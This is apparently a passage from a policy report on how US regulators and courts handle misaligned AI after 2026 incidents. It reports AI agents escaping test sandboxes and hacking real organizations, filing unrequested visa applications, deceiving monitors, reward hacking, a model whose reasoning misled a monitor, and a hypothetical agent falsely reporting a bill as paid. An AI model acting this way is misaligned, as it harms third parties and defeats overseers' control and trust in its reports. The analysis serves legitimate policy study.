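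The foundation replaced its purpose but kept most of its methods. Volunteers still collected money every January, and the money still funded research into preventing a condition that disabled children. Birth defects suited this approach less well than polio had, because they include many conditions with different causes and no single vaccine could prevent them all. The foundation's early publicity still presented them as one preventable problem. The foundation did hire new experts, including Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard test of newborns' health.

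This case shows that an organization can survive the end of its mission, and that its supporters may accept a new one if they can keep doing familiar work. It is much weaker evidence about agencies, because a charity's leaders can adopt a new purpose without asking a legislature, and donors who dislike it can leave. The foundation also had little of its old work left, whereas an agency that takes on a new problem usually still has its existing duties, such as investigating burglaries or inspecting kitchens. Finally, the foundation had to change because it had succeeded, so the case can't show whether failure would also force an organization to change.

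Other organizations in this position have done worse. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, lost its purpose as Social Security grew and ended up selling vitamins and holding social events.

### Six conditions

Together, the theories and cases suggest six conditions that make mission redefinition more likely.

| Condition | Why it might matter | Evidence to look for |
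|---|---|---|
| Undeniable failure | Gives outsiders a reason to intervene (Posen) | An event the agency itself describes as its failure |
| New legal authority | Protects the new work in court and in the budget | A statute that names the problem |
| Staff of a new profession with careers of their own | Creates people whose promotion depends on the new work (Rosen) | Separate hiring, job titles and promotion |
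| Measurable result | Lets the new work compete with the old at budget time | A published figure that the old work does not improve |
| Outside constituency | Rewards or punishes the agency for years afterward (Carpenter, Andrews) | Groups that testify, lobby or sue |
| Protected unit | Keeps the old culture from taking over the new task (Wilson) | A separate budget and chain of command |

The four earlier cases and the Corps score as follows. The polio foundation is left out because it needed no statute.

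| Case | Failure | Law | Profession | Measure | Constituency | Unit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors before 2008 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Absorbed the problem |
| EPA and greenhouse gases | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Adapted its tools, then dropped the problem |
| FDA and learning software | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Adapted one tool, kept its mission |
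| Cyber Command | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Redefined the mission in a new organization |
| Army Corps of Engineers | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly redefined its mission |

Some of these scores are debatable. EPA gets "partly" for law because the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, but Congress wrote no new statute for them. The FDA opened a Digital Health Center of Excellence in 2020, which gave software specialists their own unit, but the ordinary review offices still decide which devices may go on sale.

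The table roughly matches what the theories predict, with none of the conditions present where absorption was most complete. But the number of conditions present does not predict much. If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half, the FDA and the Corps both score 3.5, yet the Corps changed considerably more. Cyber Command scores only 4. It had little in common with the Corps besides a new law and a run of embarrassments, so the same kind of change may come about in more than one way.

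No single condition seems to be enough. NASA had an undeniable failure in 1986, yet 17 years later it was treating foam strikes on its shuttles as normal. American bank supervisors had both a failure and a major statute by 2010, but they still changed less than their British counterparts, whose law also gave one committee the job of protecting the whole financial system.

### How far to trust the list

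Scholars tend to study organizations that changed, because there is a story to tell about them. Zegart similarly criticizes popular management books for examining only successful companies, finding something they share and calling it the key to success. Suppose 100 agencies face a new problem, 80 of them set up a protected unit, and 10 of the 100 change their missions. If eight of those 10 had a protected unit, a scholar who studied only those 10 would conclude that protected units are nearly essential. But 10 percent of the agencies with a unit changed their missions (8 of 80), and so did 10 percent of those without one (2 of 20), so the unit made no difference.

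Andrews avoided part of this trap by including an agency that lagged, but nobody has drawn a random sample of agencies facing new problems.

The conditions also tend to occur together. A disaster leads to hearings, the hearings lead to a statute, and the statute creates an office and pays for specialists, who then form a professional association that lobbies Congress. An agency with one condition will often have four, and it is hard to tell which of them caused the change. The table cannot separate their effects, because six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and it has only five cases.

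The theory's hardest test is prediction, because it is easy to call a failure undeniable once an agency has admitted it, or a result measurable once somebody has measured it. A scorer who knows the outcome will be tempted to settle doubtful cases in the theory's favor, and the scores above have this weakness. The conditions about law, careers and units are less open to this bias because statutes, job listings and budgets record them at the time.

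In a fairer test, people would score a set of agencies from such documents, publish the scores, and check perhaps ten years later which agencies had changed. Researchers could start now by recording which of the agencies handling misaligned AI have a statute that names the problem, a career path for people who test models, and a budget that a cybersecurity office cannot take back.

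## Misaligned AI treated as a cybersecurity or misuse problem

Models from companies other than OpenAI also escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, Google and Meta said that their models had gotten out of *sandboxes*, the isolated environments that companies test them in, and hacked real organizations, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes. American officials therefore had several chances to decide how to classify the problem, and the prediction is that they would treat it as cybersecurity or misuse.

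### What people called the incidents

People readily described the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as cyber incidents. Two days after OpenAI's first statement, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia 2026) covered a bill responding to what the article's summary called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30, the Associated Press published *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan 2026). Representative Greg Casar, in a letter to the company, and Anthropic itself both called them "cybersecurity incidents".

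But people who used the label did not necessarily overlook what the AI systems themselves did. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year one of its models had acted outside its authorized container, or whether the company had told anyone. A list of repaired security flaws would not include that information. By September, Senator Adam Schiff was writing about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

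### The October guidance

The main federal document on these incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), came out in mid-October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it with the NSA's AI security center and CISA. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI center, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CISA had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force.

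The guidance appears to support the prediction. The agencies labeled it "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and based it on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its manual for handling computer security incidents. Two of the three agencies are responsible for defending networks. The agencies attributed what was new about the incidents mainly to the systems' autonomy and hacking skill.

The definitions are much harder to reconcile with the prediction. The agencies define an *SI control incident* as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether to define the task or to preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, or secretly builds a trigger into a model, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. The definition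 thus separates misuse from misalignment, much as Shah and colleagues did.

In a footnote the agencies explain how this differs from a cybersecurity incident. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but the two kinds are "not coextensive", and the agencies give examples with no hacking in them, such as unauthorized payments. Their definitions would sort some typical events as follows:

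| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal has an AI agent break into a bank | Yes | No, a person instructed it |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads them leaks files | Yes | No, an adversary instructed it |
| Agents in a hacking test break into a real company | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with valid access to a firm's bank account makes a payment nobody authorized | Possibly, if it broke a security policy | Yes |

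So the agencies renamed the problem but kept the feature they were predicted to drop. They did this less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure, in a document that many readers would have considered to be about cybersecurity.

The definition covers what an agent did but not why, so it would include both an agent whose training rewarded it for breaking rules and one that misread a vague instruction. This suits incident responders, who have to classify an incident before anyone knows the cause, but it gives nobody a reason to examine the agent's training afterward. The practices are also voluntary, so the agencies cannot use them to require tests for uninstructed actions or to hold back a model that fails. The agencies left a scale for the severity of control incidents to future work.

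### Twenty visa applications

The break-ins really were cyber incidents, so they cannot show whether officials were fitting misaligned AI into their existing missions. A better test is a case in which an AI system did something nobody asked for without breaking into anything.

In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the department's public online form, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A department official said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

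The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force described these events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this a "critical national security obligation". Curi and colleagues wrote of "security incidents". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the same order as covering "rogue behavior". Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) under the heading "Alignment" and rated the behavior much less severe than the summer's break-ins.

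The officials could not plausibly call the visa filings hacking, so they used two other categories they already had, fraud and national security. Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, which is hard to attribute to the company here, and it is at best unclear whether the model had one. The Force also asked for much the same things that are required of a company that loses customers' data, which has to notify people, help those affected, cooperate with the police and tighten its safeguards. The Force did not specifically ask why the model had filled in the forms.

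However, the order covered any incident "involving their models", which is far broader than a breach. It put the duty on the developer, and the leaders called it "not optional", although they named no penalty. The visa filings would have to go under "other issues" in the reporting system that Stan described, but they fit the October guidance, where the agencies list unauthorized interactions with outside parties as an example of a control incident.

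The Force wrote its statement on the day it heard from Anthropic, so its wording may reflect haste more than a settled view. Still, the case involved no hacking, and the most senior officials applied existing terms and tools to it while the specialists had a better category almost ready.

### Warnings about malicious users

The agencies' public warnings in late autumn were about human attackers. On November 30, CISA issued an alert about *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that lets attackers hand much of their hacking to AI agents. The next day, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, the bureau's six-step approach to protecting critical infrastructure. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's view that these tools let people attack more organizations faster but do not change the attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit.

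This is ordinary misuse, and CISA's reading of it seems sound. Hackers with AI agents still get in through unpatched software and stolen passwords, so the usual defenses apply. Security professionals told Zurier that the government was responding to recent outages and to attacks on the Treasury, the Air Force, the FBI and the CIA. The advisories therefore show at most what CISA and the FBI were focused on that month, not that officials were recasting misalignment as misuse. If control incidents continued for a year and the two agencies still warned only about criminals and spies, that would be stronger evidence of recasting.

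### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Fitting a new problem into an existing mission does harm only if the feature left out matters, and some experts, including Klonick, think that feature did not matter much in 2026. According to Johnson, cybersecurity experts said that the companies' sandboxes lacked basic controls and outside monitoring. Other critics asked why OpenAI and Anthropic relied on small nonprofits such as METR to examine incidents instead of established security firms, whose business is doing that work.

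Anthropic's own findings give this side its best evidence. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of its three July incidents and a fourth it had found since. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as severe.

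The same assessment contains the best evidence against relying on security alone. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to "operational failures" because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. But when its researchers reran the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm and mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could do damage.

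If the company had treated what happened in July only as a security matter, it would have repaired the tests and never learned this. The finding also matters for security. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Whether better isolation or a better-behaved model helps more depends on whether an agent is supposed to be online. In a recreated test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Suppose a setup mistake leaves 100 such tests connected to the internet. Mythos 5 would cause about 80 incidents, and a newer model about 30. If the company kept Mythos 5 but cut setup mistakes by 90 percent, there would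 be about eight. Most real tests do have a legitimate solution, so the actual numbers would be much lower, but better isolation is the more effective remedy when agents are supposed to be offline.

Suppose the company connects 100 agents to the internet on purpose, because their work requires it. Fixing the setup would not prevent any incidents, and apart from what monitors can stop, whether there are 80 incidents or 30 depends on the model. This situation is already common. The visa form was open to the public, so there was no barrier for the model to break. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model access.

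The evidence only partly supports the common objection that security measures leave the causes in training untouched. OpenAI traced much of its agents' behavior to reward hacking, but Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. That reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it, and extra alignment training reduced it. Regulators who wanted to go beyond security could require developers to rerun incidents with altered evidence and allow independent investigations. Anthropic did both voluntarily, with METR as the independent investigator.

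### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the risks of the most advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its renewed focus would protect people from those who would use AI against the country's institutions, and the institute formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. This looks like a clear example of a government recasting AI safety as security, though it cannot have been a response to the break-ins, which happened more than a year later.

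The institute's research was broader than its name suggested. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The institute would have had little reason to fund this work if it had come to treat misalignment as only a security problem.

The institute is a counterexample to the idea that a security label settles what an agency works on, but a weaker one to the prediction, which concerns agencies with established missions. It was barely a year old when it got its new name and had hired AI researchers from the start, so it had no older core task to fit the problem into. It also advises and tests but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The American center has a similar history. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the center's name in June 2025, and 16 months later the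 center helped write the definition of a control incident.

### Bills for a new regulator

Early proposals in Congress mostly gave work to existing bodies. A House discussion draft from June, which Rep. Obernolte's office summarized section by section, would have written the Commerce Department's AI center into law. The bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

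Pressure for something stronger grew in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they objected that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents. The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

By December 4 there were three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

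| Proposal | Main approach | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations verify models, with no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards | Two House Democrats and one Republican |

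The SAFE AI Act comes closest to treating misalignment as a problem in its own right. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and its evaluators would test models before internal use, when the summer's incidents happened. The Commerce secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would start after 18 months.

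The Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the auditors check whether models take actions nobody requested, the requirement would be the administration's clearest departure from the prediction so far. If they mainly check network defenses, the audits would be ordinary security work, as predicted.

### Scoring the case

The six conditions that make mission redefinition more likely give the American response this score as of early December 2026:

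| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undeniable failure | Partly | The incidents are undeniable, but no agency has described one as its own failure |
| New legal authority | No | All three proposals are still pending |
| New profession | Partly | CAISSI evaluates AI models, but the government's June hiring order asked for cybersecurity specialists |
| Measurable result | No | No agency publishes a count of control incidents |
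| Outside constituency | Yes | Advocacy groups are lobbying for binding rules |
| Protected unit | Partly | CAISSI exists, but no statute protects it |

Counting each "partly" as half a point, the total is 2.5, the same as for EPA, but the individual gaps are more informative. EPA had a measure but no protected unit, and the AI agencies are closer to the reverse. The SAFE AI Act would provide the legal authority and probably the profession, since the government would have to hire and retain evaluators. The government could create the missing measure without an act of Congress by counting control incidents, because the agencies have already defined the term and the Force has told companies to report what their models do.

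## Misaligned AI treated as a consumer-protection problem

Unlike the agencies that wrote the voluntary October guidance, the FTC and the state attorneys general can take companies to court under laws about how businesses treat their customers and the public. The main federal law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress chose broad wording because any list of bad practices would soon have been out of date.

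### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC (1983) told Congress that a deception case has three elements:

1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.
3. It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to show that a company fooled anyone. But it does not hold a company responsible for every misunderstanding, such as a few people's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

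A practice can be *unfair* without any false statement. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC wrote that an unfair practice must cause consumers an injury that meets three conditions:

- It is substantial. Trivial and speculative harms do not count, but a small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm can.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

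In the decade before the letter, the commission used its unfairness power against supposed violations of "public policy", and this alarmed Congress. Congress wrote the cost-benefit test into law in 1994, according to a later FTC account.

### A model that deceives its user

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays household bills, and advertises that the agent always tells customers exactly what it did. One month the electricity company's website rejects a payment. Because its training rewarded reports of success, the agent reports that it paid the bill, and the electricity company charges the customer a $50 late fee.

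For a deception case, the FTC needs a misleading representation that it can attribute to the company. There are three candidates:

| Representation | Whose is it? | What would end the deception |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement's promise | The company's | Withdrawing the promise |
| The implied promise that a product on sale is fit for its purpose | The company's | Clearly warning buyers that the agent sometimes misreports payments |
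| The agent's message that it paid the bill | The company's, if the agent counts as its tool | Making the agent report truthfully |

The company can correct the advertisement and the implied promise by changing what it tells buyers. It has to fix the agent only if the agent's message counts as the company's own statement. Section 5 therefore applies more easily to a company's claims about its model than to the model's behavior.

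None of the three elements of deception requires intent, so the FTC would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the false report, or that the agent meant to deceive. Hacking law would be harder to apply, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to cover agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

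An unfairness case would depend on how the FTC defined the practice. Suppose the agent handles 20 million bills a year, saves customers $1 worth of time on each, and falsely reports payment once in every thousand bills. Customers save about $20 million and pay 20,000 late fees of $50 each, or $1 million. If the practice is selling the agent, the benefits far outweigh the injury. But suppose the company could have prevented the false reports by spending $200,000 on software that checks each payment. If the practice is selling the agent without that check, the company saved $200,000 and cost its customers $1 million. The FTC also defined the practice narrowly in its cases against hacked companies, such as a hotel chain, where it challenged the weak security rather than the whole business.

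The company could reply that customers might have avoided the fees by checking their bank accounts. Checking takes little effort, but having to do it defeats much of the purpose of having the agent. A prominent warning would strengthen the company's defense without making the agent more honest.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because the agents made no statement to a customer and the model that led the attack was not on sale. The FTC would have to rely on what OpenAI had told the public about its testing, or argue that poor isolation was an unfair practice that injured consumers as well as another company.

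### The FTC's record on AI

Most of the FTC's earlier AI cases were about exaggerated claims. In September 2024 it announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* groups together the three that concerned promises that AI would help customers earn money. The other two were against DoNotPay, which had sold its AI service as a "robot lawyer", and Rytr, a writing tool that could produce unlimited product reviews for $29 a month.

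The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others with fake reviews, and that offering the tool was unfair. It did not accuse the company itself of lying. The FTC's final order in December 2024 banned Rytr from selling such a service for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the commission had not identified a single published fake review written with the tool. He wrote that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be breaking the law. He argued that a company selling a tool with both honest and dishonest uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. He added that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI".

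Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and that December the commission withdrew the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the complaint had not shown any actual or likely injury to consumers.

Rytr was a misuse case, because the feared deception would have come from the tool's customers. Ferguson's argument about what a company knows of its customers' plans does not apply when an AI agent misleads the customer. The demand for evidence of injury still applies, and it would make it harder for the FTC to act on a dangerous model before the model harms anyone.

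On July 1, 2026, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal carried out an executive order about state laws that might make developers alter their models' answers. The FTC (2026) argued that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's output for undisclosed ideological reasons. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the misleading claim would come from the companies' own marketing, which has long presented AI as a source of the best available answer.

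The FTC's proposal comes close to addressing misalignment, because it concerns AI systems that serve aims their users do not know about. But Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that technical errors would not automatically break the law, while deliberate, undisclosed changes could. A misaligned model has an aim that its developer did not choose, so its false answers would probably count as errors. A company can also avoid the charge by being truthful about its model's aims, according to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it cannot disclose an aim it has not detected.

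*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (ZwillGen, 2026) argues that the FTC's AI policy proposal misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects to the government acting as "the arbiter of truth" and urges the FTC to return to protecting consumers.

### The investigation of AI developers

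At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson, who would soon also help lead the Super Intelligence Force, said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws should be tried before Congress wrote new ones. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson also criticized describing AI agents as if they were people, because companies could use such descriptions to escape blame. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", Ferguson said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

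This is a sensible position on liability, since a company shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming its software. But it misdescribes the summer's incidents, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A malfunctioning machine would be a better comparison. Its manufacturer can be liable, but a regulator would then have to ask why it malfunctioned.

On September 30 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Ruberry (*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026) called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation also covers METR, an outside evaluator, and reportedly looks at companies' controls on agents, their handling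 of consumer data and the sandbox escapes. Its reported scope is therefore broader than that of the FTC's earlier cases about advertising.

The companies had signed the White House accord the day before, and Zweifel-Keegan expects that the FTC can enforce such commitments. A company that publicly promises a safeguard but does not provide it may be misleading its customers, and the FTC presumes that claims about safety are material.

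### California's complaint

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance under state law. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that endangers a whole community, and California cities and counties have used it against makers of lead paint.

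In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". They allege that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure sandboxes.

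Yet the same lawyers describe the models much as an alignment researcher might. They write that the models behave unpredictably, often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete a task, and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. They say OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They also quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term.

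The two descriptions are compatible. A dog owner is more clearly at fault if the dog has bitten people before, and the state similarly uses the models' record to show what OpenAI knew. Its case requires both that the models are deceptive and hard to control and that people made an ordinary business decision to test them. The lawyers reject as science fiction only the idea that the models' behavior excuses the company.

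*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents from the complaint. Agents got into RubyGems, which hosts code that many applications use, and took data from Australian government websites. Some reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses, a kind of harm familiar to consumer-protection lawyers. Others got administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

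The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take the profits from the practices the state objects to, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, which is trivial for the company. If each misled user counts, a million users would cost it $2.5 billion, but that penalty would be for OpenAI's statements about its safeguards, not for its agents' conduct.

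OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company takes misalignment seriously and, among other steps since July, had published technical and independent reports and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. The company said it had also notified the affected organizations (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

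OpenAI describes the problem as a scientific one that all labs share, which makes it sound like nobody's fault. The state describes it as a foreseeable failure of safeguards, which makes it sound like negligence. A problem that every lab knows about is also foreseeable, so OpenAI's reply doesn't rebut the state's main point. The reply also doesn't address whether OpenAI's earlier promises were misleading.

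The objection that OpenAI is being singled out is stronger against Bonta than against a private suit filed four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), joined by Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It uses the same unfair-competition law, and its examples include the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no break-in.

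### Strengths and weaknesses of the approach

Consumer-protection law lets officials act without settling whether an AI system has goals. They only need to show what a company said, what it did and who was hurt as a result. They can also demand documents. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and learned about the 80 losses of control, although the office says most of what it received was already public or heavily redacted.

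The law can also give companies a reason to test their models. The FTC has long treated objective advertising claims without a reasonable basis as deceptive, so a company that advertises its agents as well contained should have evidence that they are. A company that makes no such claim doesn't need that evidence. Companies might therefore promise less, or investigate their own incidents less thoroughly to avoid creating evidence for a lawsuit. Weaker investigations would do serious harm, because much of what the public knows about misaligned agents comes from the developers' own reports.

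Most consumer-protection cases begin after something has gone wrong. There are exceptions, since a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, and a court can order a company to stop a nuisance before it does more damage. But officials still need evidence of danger to consumers or the public. A model that secretly sabotages its developer's safety research might harm no one outside the company for years.

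A model that behaves well in every test and badly once people rely on it would also be hard to catch. Its developer could truthfully advertise the test results and have a reasonable basis for calling the model safe. Until the model caused harm, the FTC would have no false claim to challenge and no visible injury to cite. A regulator would need its own staff to look for such a model before release, and Section 5 does not require companies to get a model approved. If the FTC tried to read an approval requirement into the law, courts would be as skeptical as they were when EPA stretched the Clean Air Act.

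The commission may not want to take on misaligned AI anyway. In its 1980 letter, it recalled turning down a petition for fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans because bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons. It could give the same reason for leaving misalignment to CAISI.

### The four questions

| | FTC | California |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | Yes, unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, unfair competition and public nuisance |
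| Old tool | Yes, an investigation under Section 5 | Yes, subpoenas and a lawsuit |
| Old measure of success | Not yet known | Partly, penalties and profits, but also changes to OpenAI's practices |
| Feature dropped | Partly, since Ferguson's comparison assumes that someone instructed the agent | Partly, since the suit covers uninstructed conduct but says little about its causes in training |

Both responses fit the prediction on name and tool. But California's lawyers made the models' uninstructed behavior central to their case, whereas the prediction was that this feature would disappear. They also accuse OpenAI of obstructing efforts to find out what went wrong and how to fix it, which suggests they care about causes even though their legal theory does not require it.

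A settlement or court order would show how far that interest goes. If OpenAI had only to pay a penalty, correct its public statements and strengthen its sandboxes, the state would have handled the problem as an ordinary consumer-protection case. An order to test models for uninstructed actions, with an outside expert reporting the results, would give officials a lasting role in dealing with misalignment under a law that does not mention AI, provided the order survived changes in leadership. The FTC's order against Rytr was supposed to last 20 years, but the commission withdrew it after one.
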